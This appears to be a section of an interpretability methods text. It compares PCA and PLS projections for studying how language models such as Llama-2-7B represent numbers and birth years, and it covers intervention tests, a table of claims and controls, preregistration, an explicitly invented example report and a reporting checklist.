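In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) intervened on Llama-2-7B's representation of birth years. They put the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 into a prompt ending "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. At the last token of the name in layer 8, they replaced one person's score along a direction with another person's and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If the model used only that direction to determine the birth year, its answer would change to the second person's decade.

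The last column of the table gives the mean squared difference, in decades, between the model's expected answer and the second person's decade. It is 13.7 without any intervention.

| Direction | R² for birth year | Variance along the direction | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.93 | 0.02 | 13.7 |
| Ridge, best penalty | 0.75 | 3.83 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.31 | 8.28 | 6.4 |

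The last direction comes from Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until interventions along it have the intended effect, regardless of how well it predicts the target. Interventions along the DAS direction had the largest effect, even though it fit the target worst. The least-squares direction fit best, but intervening along it had no effect.

These R² values come from the data used for fitting. On held-out people, R² was 0.62 for least squares and 0.72 for ridge, so choosing the probe with the higher held-out R² would have given the right direction here, but this doesn't always work. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer that predicts sequences from a simple random process. In that model, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's squared error on held-out data, but the least-squares direction had almost no effect on the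 output.

A direction's variance is also an unreliable guide to whether the model uses it. The top principal component of the birth-year hidden states has about 6,700 times the variance of the best ridge direction (25,570), but the ridge direction puts little weight on that component. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. At the second number, the top principal component in layer 13 affected the answer, but they needed DAS to find a direction that mattered in the output of the attention head that copies the first number to that position. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, trains a mask to select principal components because PCA doesn't indicate which ones matter.

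The ridge results are also relevant to PLS, because a ridge probe approaches the first PLS component as its penalty grows. Emneby and colleagues found that a larger penalty improved the effect up to a point and then weakened it, probably because of sampling noise in the top component. With 8,000 people, a component with a variance of 25,570 that is unrelated to birth year would typically still have a covariance of about √25,570/√8,000 ≈ 1.8 with the standardised target. A component with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with birth year has a covariance of only 1. PLS weights components by covariance, so it could give more weight to the unrelated one.

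### How to run an intervention

A basic intervention has four steps:

1. Split the examples by value. Use one part to choose the layer and fit the direction *v*, then scale *v* to length 1.
2. Run the model on held-out prompts. At the chosen layer and token, replace the hidden state *h* with *h* + α*v*, using several positive and negative values of α.
3. Record the output for each α, such as the number in the answer or the probability of "yes".
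4. Repeat the second and third steps with many random directions of length 1 and the same values of α, and compare the changes.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) follows the same principle for PC1. It fits the component on training items and tests both prediction and intervention on held-out items.

α should stay within the range of scores that real prompts produce. A much larger shift creates hidden states that never occur naturally, and the model may respond to them through pathways it doesn't normally use. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying scores from real people.

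Shifts along random directions should be as long as the shift being tested, because any sufficiently large disturbance can change an answer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model chooses its output language, uses random shifts of matched length. This control is fairly easy to beat because most random directions barely overlap with whatever the model uses. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction. The first PLS component fitted to shuffled targets is a harder control. It has no real relation to the quantity but, like the real component, tends towards high-variance directions.

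Shifting a representation along the direction tests whether changing its score is enough to change the output. To test whether the score is necessary for a correct answer, a researcher can replace every prompt's score with the average across prompts and leave all perpendicular directions unchanged. If the model still answers correctly, it can get the information elsewhere.

### Comparing recalled facts

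In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tested PLS directions on questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, which require the model to recall two numbers and compare them. Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that shifts along PLS directions can change a single recalled number.

The researchers took 5,000 entities from Wikidata, removed those whose values Llama-3-8B-Instruct got wrong, and built 5,000 yes-or-no questions from the rest. The accuracies below are for the best of ten prompts.

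| Quantity | Recall accuracy | Comparison accuracy | Effect of the PLS shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 72% | 76% | clearly above random directions |
| Death year | 67% | 75% | clearly above random directions |
| Latitude | 72% | 56% | closer to random directions |

A PLS regression with five components reached an R² above 0.8 for all three quantities. The researchers then added a multiple of the first component to the hidden state at the last token of the second name. They measured the share of questions whose answer changed and plotted it for each layer, but they give no percentages in the text.

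Latitude is another example of a good fit without a strong effect. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the direction may not matter much here, possibly because the model was almost guessing on the latitude questions.

The shifts worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. Tests on birth years in two other models gave a similar result. The effect peaked around layer 11 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and near layers 3 and 12 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it disappeared by about layer 16 in both. Hindupur and colleagues found that in layer 14 the same Qwen model copies the first of two written numbers to the second, and that it has a direction for the answer by the end of layer 15. If it compares recalled years in a similar way, a shift at the second name after these layers comes too late to affect the comparison.

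If a shift makes the second person's birth year later, the answer to "Was X born before Y?" should change only from no to yes. The researchers measured the share of answers that changed in either direction, which can't distinguish the effect of a later birth year from general disruption. Their experiment is good evidence that the PLS direction affects comparisons of years, but it doesn't show how the effect depends on the size of the shift or whether PC1 would have worked equally well.

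### A case where PCA and PLS agree

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied how models track which object is in which box. A typical prompt lists seven objects and their boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ends with a question about what Box Z contains. The quantity of interest is the box's place in the list, numbered from 0 to 6.

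The researchers collected hidden states at the box label in the question. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the place in the list increased along PC1. They also fitted PLS to predict that place. Regressions on the first PCA component and on the first PLS component both scored close to one, so each component contained almost all the information about the order.

They then shifted the hidden state for Box Z along PC1 in equal steps, with the second component set to a fixed value. The seven objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat.

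| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

Dai and colleagues suggest that the map repeats and the coat is missing because each position in the list covers a range along PC1, so a step may stay within a range or skip one. Across six data sets of 1,000 prompts each, the model's preference for an object peaked when the number of steps roughly matched the object's position. They report no random-direction baseline, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the objects in the right order.

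PC1 could have reflected the number of tokens before the box instead of the box's place in the list. To check, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the list. PC1 scores still correlated strongly with place in the list and hardly at all with filler length.

PCA and PLS agree because PC1 tracks the order so well. The earlier bound on the angle between the two sets of scores also applies to the angle between the two directions, with *s*₂/*s*₁ in place of *s*₂²/*s*₁². If the PC1 scores correlate with the target at 0.98, the directions are at most 11.5° apart, even if the second component has as much variance as the first. If it has a quarter as much, the limit falls to 5.8°. A shift along the PLS direction would therefore be nearly the same as a shift along PC1.

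PC1 probably tracked the order so well because of how the prompts were designed. The sentences all have the same form while the objects vary, so position in the list is the main systematic difference between them. The target also runs evenly from 0 to 6, so no extreme value dominates the PLS direction, as can happen with raw numbers spanning several powers of ten. In the birth-year hidden states, by contrast, the dominant component is one that the best ridge direction ignores.

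### What the response to a shift can show

If larger shifts steadily produce larger answers, and random shifts don't, the later layers respond to ordered information along the direction. That doesn't prove the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studied vectors extracted from example sentences and added to a model's hidden states to influence its choice of sentence structure. The vectors contained a signal for how unexpected each example was, and editing the signal changed the model's choices as predicted. But if the model used the signal without such edits, the unedited vectors should have made unexpected examples more influential, and they did not.

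A steady response doesn't reveal the spacing either. Suppose the model places a number *x* at position *f*(*x*) along the direction, and the later layers turn positions into answers through a function *g*. After a shift of α, the answer is

$$g(f(x)+\alpha)$$

If the later layers read the number only from this direction and normally reproduced it correctly, *g* would have to be the inverse of *f*. Equal shifts would then multiply the answer by a constant factor if *f* were logarithmic, or add a constant amount if it were linear. The birth-year results suggest that the model also gets information from elsewhere, because copying another person's complete score along the best direction only halved the squared error. The response to a shift then depends on how the later layers combine the sources.

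Yes-or-no questions are even less informative, because any increasing scale puts the numbers in the same order. In the number task of Hindupur and colleagues, neurons in layers 14 and 15 convert the two numbers' positions into a signal for which number is larger. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations changed which of the prompt's two numbers the model chose, but did not make it output 60.

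In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of scale when models compared lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. For close comparisons in Qwen3-4B-Base, a linear model using only which numeral and which unit were larger predicted the preferred answer with an R² of 0.76, compared with 0.06 when it used the logarithmic differences instead. Intervening on the number and unit differences also changed answers, but the researchers expressed both differences as logarithms, so these experiments don't test logarithmic against linear spacing.

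### Three directions at one layer

An intervention could still show whether PCA and PLS disagree about something the model uses. The direct test would compare interventions along PC1, the first PLS component for the raw number and the first PLS component for its logarithm, all fitted to the same hidden states. No published study appears to have done this. El-Shangiti's group intervened only along PLS components, and Dai's group did not intervene along any. Zhu and colleagues changed outputs by adding vectors along their number directions, but did not compare PCA and PLS. Emneby and colleagues made the closest comparison, but they included no PLS direction or logarithmic target, and the birth years in their data cover too narrow a range to separate the raw number from its logarithm.

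The test needs numbers that span several powers of ten and a task whose answer is a number, such as adding zero. Cacioli found a much stronger effect at an early layer of Llama than at a later one, so the choice of layer matters. To avoid favouring one projection, the researcher can swap complete hidden states between prompts and choose the layer where this changes the answer most. Shifts along all three directions should then be equal in length, because shifts of one standard deviation would be longest along PC1 and give it an advantage.

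Even when the shifts have equal lengths, the two directions may overlap too much for a simple comparison of their effects. In the parabola example, PC1 and the first PLS component for the raw target were 24° apart, so a shift of length 1 along the PLS direction moves a hidden state 0.91 along PC1 and 0.41 along the bend. If the model didn't use the bend, the PLS shift could still have about 91% of the effect of a PC1 shift.

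The researcher should therefore also shift the representations along only the part of each PLS direction that is perpendicular to PC1. If this has no more effect than the controls, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the extra variation that makes the PLS spacing different. If it changes the answer in the expected direction, the model responds to something related to magnitude that PC1 misses. Repeating the test on numbers with the same number of digits would show whether the model is responding only to digit count.

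## Choosing the projection that fits the claim

The claim "this model represents numbers logarithmically" could be about the spacing along one direction, the distances between whole hidden states, or the scale the model uses to work out its answers. Each meaning needs a different measurement, so a researcher should write down the claim before choosing the projection. The claim should name the model, layer, token and range of numbers, as well as the direction if it is about spacing.

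### Six claims and their tests

| Claim | Projection or measure | Required control | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value can be decoded | Ridge probe or multi-component PLS, scored on held-out numbers | Random targets with the same digit count | Held-out error no lower than the control's, despite ample data |
| The values lie in order along some direction | First PLS component on a log or rank target, with held-out Spearman ρ | Targets shuffled within each digit count | ρ no higher than the control's for any target |
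| Order is the dominant variation | PC1, with its variance share and ρ | Same templates for every number, a second sampling scheme, smooth random data | PC1 follows something else, or the order appears only on later components |
| Spacing is compressed along a named direction | Gaps between group averages on that direction, held out if PLS chose it | Other target scales, fixed digit count | Equal differences in value take up equal room |
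| The whole representation of magnitude is compressed | Distances in the full space | Mantel test, fixed digit count | A linear scale predicts the distances at least as well, or equal differences give equal steps at a fixed digit count |
| The model uses the order | Interventions along the direction | Random directions and PLS on shuffled targets | The output changes no more than under the controls |

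A failed linear probe rules out only linear decoding. If intervening on a direction has no effect, that is evidence only against a causal role for that direction at the layer and token tested.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. AlQuabeh and colleagues measured spacing along PC1, which bears on the fourth claim, but concluded that language models "encode numerical values with structured compression", which sounds like the fifth. It would be closer to their data to say that groups around successive powers of ten lie about equally far apart along PC1 at layer 3 of Mistral-7B (β of 1.05), and that PC1 accounts for 44% of the variance there.

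Another control for the first five claims is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this and reports that, for probing, it removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller. The control is well suited to numbers because a random network still receives different tokens for different numbers and, with many tokenizers, more tokens for longer ones. If PC1 also puts the numbers in order in the random network, training isn't needed to explain the order.

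### The case for each default

The best argument for PCA is that the spacing it shows cannot come from a target. Two researchers with the same hidden states and the same scaling get the same PC1. With PLS, they would also have to agree on a target, which involves more than choosing between raw values and logarithms. For birth years, Heinzerling and Inui fitted the year that the model gave as its answer, whereas Emneby and colleagues fitted the person's true birth year.

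The best argument for PLS is that ordered information may account for very little of the variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) illustrates how much this share can vary between tasks, although truth is a category and not an ordered quantity. Across nine tasks at one layer, the direction a probe used to separate true from false statements held between 0.5% and 29.3% of the variance, with an average of 7.5%. The perpendicular direction with the most variance held 26.9% on average. A researcher who looked only at the leading component would probably have noticed the distinction between true and false in some tasks and missed it in others.

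Much of the disagreement is about whether high variance makes a direction important to the model. The interventions on birth years suggest that variance is a poor guide to importance, which weakens the case for PCA as a general default. For most studies, PLS on a log or rank target is better for finding order, but PC1 together with full-space distances is better for describing spacing.

PLS can still give strong evidence about spacing when the spacing it finds differs from the spacing its target favours. A raw target favours directions that set the large numbers far apart, so if the numbers are compressed anyway, the target can't be the reason. The same compression would be much weaker evidence under a log target, while linear spacing would be much stronger evidence under a log target than under a raw one.

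### When PCA and PLS disagree

1. **Compare the methods at one layer, on the same examples.** In the number-line study, the PCA and PLS layers differed in all six models, by one layer in GPT-2 Large and by seven in Pythia-2.8B. The rule for picking a layer can also favour one kind of spacing. R² for the raw value tends to be highest where the spacing is closest to linear, so choosing the PLS layer by R² favours a high β. Held-out ρ is a safer criterion because it ignores the size of the gaps.

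2. **Report the angle between the directions and the variance along each.** If θ is the angle between PC1 and the PLS direction, and *V* is the variance along each, the correlation between their scores is

$$\mathrm{Corr} = \cos\theta\,\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{PC1}}}{V_{\text{PLS}}}}$$

Two directions 60° apart that account for 40% and 16% of the variance give scores that correlate at 0.79, so a large angle does not mean the plots look unrelated. Angles also need a reference point, since even random directions are nearly perpendicular. Emneby and colleagues report angles to the direction they had optimised for its effect on the output. Their best ridge direction was 26° from it, and their least-squares direction was 85° from it.

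3. **Refit PLS on the logarithm and the rank.** If β on held-out numbers changes clearly with the target, the hidden states vary with magnitude along more than one direction.

4. **Add components until the picture is stable.** The thing to watch is the set of distances between group averages within the space of the first *k* components, not the fit of a PLS regression. A stopping rule could be that the ratios between the gaps change by less than 5% over two additions. If PCA and PLS settle on the same ratios, the original disagreement came from looking at too few directions.

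5. **Measure the distances in the full space.** These show what both projections left out.

6. **Repeat the comparison at a fixed digit count.** AlQuabeh and colleagues could do part of this with the numbers they already have. Their group around 100 runs from 81 to 120, so 19 of its 40 numbers have only two digits, and the later groups are split in the same way. On a logarithmic scale, the averages for 100–120 and 981–999 are about 11 times as far apart as those for 81–99 and 100–120. If only digit count mattered, the first distance would be zero.

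The conclusions depend on which of these patterns appears.

| Outcome | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| The methods agree at the same layer | The disagreement came from comparing different hidden states |
| They differ on the fitting data but agree on held-out numbers | The PLS scores contained part of the target |
| PLS finds a held-out order and PC1 does not | The order is present, but other differences account for more of the variance |
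| PC1 shows the order and PLS on the raw value does not | A few extreme values may dominate the fit, so the log and rank results decide |
| Both show the order, but β depends on the PLS target | Each β describes one direction, and neither describes the whole representation |
| β depends on the target, and full-space steps shrink at a fixed digit count | The representation is compressed overall and also contains a less compressed direction |
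| The disagreement disappears at a fixed digit count | Digit count is the likely source |
| Neither method finds a held-out order | There is no evidence of a linear order at this layer and token |

### Choosing after seeing the results

A researcher who expects compression could run both methods and report the one that shows it. Suppose the researcher tries PC1, PLS on the raw value and PLS on the logarithm at four layers, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the 12 results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Choosing the lowest estimate would also exaggerate the compression. If each analysis estimated the power-law exponent with a standard error of 0.1, the lowest of the 12 estimates would be 0.16 too low on average.

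Real layers and projections give correlated results, so the true inflation is smaller, but the researcher can't tell by how much without repeating the whole search on data that contain no compression. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods for this problem, uses the term "double dipping" for using the same data to choose a question and answer it. Double dipping doesn't require dishonesty. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how a series of individually defensible choices can produce false positives, a problem statisticians call the garden of forking paths.

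A stricter significance threshold would help with noise, but not with disagreement between projections, which can occur without any noise. In the noise-free parabola example, PC1 and PLS on the raw value gave different spacing. Concluding from either result alone that "the model spaces numbers this way" would be wrong, and no significance test would detect the error. The only remedy is to report both directions.

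*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes that double dipping is a statistical error. It argues that researchers may use one result to set up a second test on the same data if the two results are independent. On this view, reasoning is circular only when a single result both motivates a hypothesis and counts as additional support for it. This is a fair point, and it would allow a researcher to choose a layer by a criterion unrelated to spacing. But R² on raw values and β are closely related, so choosing a layer by that R² and then testing β does not meet the independence condition.

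The usual protection is preregistration, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. For a spacing claim, the plan has to specify the layer or the rule for choosing it, the projection, the scale of the target, the sample of numbers and the result that would count as failure. Cacioli, for example, required the logarithmic scale to beat the linear one on two measures of fit, with a significant Mantel test, in at least 9 layers and at least two of the three kinds of quantity. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sets similar numerical thresholds for claims about a small transformer and argues that they stop researchers from quietly rewriting a failed claim as a weaker one.

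A plan helps only if readers can see where the study departed from it. Cacioli promised to repeat the duration and distance tests in a single unit if the model treated equal quantities in different units as dissimilar. The model did, but Cacioli did not repeat the tests and reported this in a list of deviations. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) goes further and labels every analysis as preregistered, governed by a rule written beforehand, exploratory or a pilot. In one preregistered analysis, the gain of 6.4 percentage points fell short of the threshold of 8.25, and the table lists the outcome as unclear.

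*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the objection that preregistration could bias the field towards confirming hypotheses at the expense of exploration. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) in effect answers this by allowing exploratory work without a plan, as long as researchers mark it as exploratory. One project can also include both kinds of work. Heinzerling and Inui used one numeric property to search for the best layers and tokens to edit, then kept those settings for all the other properties.

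Preregistration is easier to get around with open models than with human volunteers, because anyone can run the analysis privately first. Cacioli's experiment takes under 30 minutes per model. Experiments this short also make a better safeguard practical, which is to fix the plan on one model and test it on another released later.

Some choices will still be flexible. For example, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki rotate PLS components towards a chosen list of words to make them easier to interpret. They advise researchers to preregister the list and also report the version without it. A study of number spacing can do the same by naming one projection as primary and reporting the other too.

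### A hypothetical report

The model, study and figures in this example are invented. A researcher wants to write that "Model H represents numbers logarithmically". The main sample has five groups of 40 numbers, starting at 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, all in the same sentence templates. The researcher fits the projections on half of each group and scores them on the other half. The researcher chose layer 14 beforehand by swapping complete hidden states between separate prompts.

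| Layer 14 (invented figures) | PC1 | PLS, raw target | PLS, log target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 38% | 35% | 38% |
| Angle to PC1 | 0° | 22° | 6° |
| Held-out ρ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Held-out β | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

PLS on ranks gave the same result as PLS on logarithms, as it should with groups of equal size. The other invented results were:

- **Full-space distances:** Across the five groups, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a logarithmic scale and 0.66 with a linear one.
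- **Fixed digit count:** PLS ordered held-out three-digit numbers with a ρ of 0.91, and shuffled targets never gave more than 0.12. In the full space, the step from the 200s to the 300s was 1.1 times as long as the step from the 800s to the 900s, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.5. A logarithmic scale predicts a ratio of about 3. The 900s were farther from the 100s than the 600s were.
- **Interventions:** When the model added zero to a number, a shift along PC1 towards larger numbers raised the answer in 41% of prompts. Random shifts of the same length did so in 6%, a shift along PLS on shuffled targets in 9%, and a shift along the part of the raw-target PLS direction perpendicular to PC1 in 7%.

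These results support four conclusions:

- At layer 14, PC1 puts the five groups in order and about equally far apart. The ρ of 0.96 says nothing about the order within the groups.
- The hidden states also order three-digit numbers by size, which digit count can't explain.
- Spacing between the groups depends on the direction. It is compressed on both, and the compression under a raw target cannot be the target's doing.
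- Shifting hidden states along PC1 changes the size of the model's answers.

They do not support these:

- **"Model H represents numbers logarithmically."** The logarithmic pattern appears between groups with different digit counts and disappears among three-digit numbers, whose steps are nearly equal. Digit count is the more likely explanation.
- **"PLS distorts the spacing."** The raw-target direction lies 22° from PC1 and holds almost as much variance, so it describes the same hidden states from a slightly different angle.
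- **"The model calculates with logarithms."** The interventions show that the answers respond to PC1, but not which scale the later layers use.
- **"The model ignores the variation outside PC1."** The 7% result gives no evidence that the model uses one particular direction for one task. Other directions and tasks could give a different answer.

The researcher could instead write: "At layer 14 of Model H, groups of numbers that start at successive powers of ten are in order and about equally spaced along PC1, which accounts for 38% of the variance. We found no compression among three-digit numbers, so the equal spacing between groups may reflect digit count."

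### Reporting checklist

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, asks probing studies to report control tasks, causal tests, trends across layers and stability over random seeds and data splits. A study that makes claims about order or spacing should also report how it chose and scaled each projection. Together these requirements give the following list:

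- the claim in one sentence, with the model, layer, token and range of numbers
- the sample of numbers, the prompt templates and any scaling of the activations
- the rule for choosing the layer, and the results at every layer
- the target, its scale, and the penalty or number of components
- PC1 and PLS at the same layer, with raw, log and rank targets
- the variance share, angle to PC1, ρ and β for each direction, on held-out numbers
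- distances in the full space, and all main results at a fixed digit count
- results for shuffled targets and for a network with random weights
- the effect of interventions, or a plain statement that the study did not test whether the model uses the direction
- the variation over seeds and data splits
- the status of each analysis, from preregistered to exploratory, and every departure from the plan
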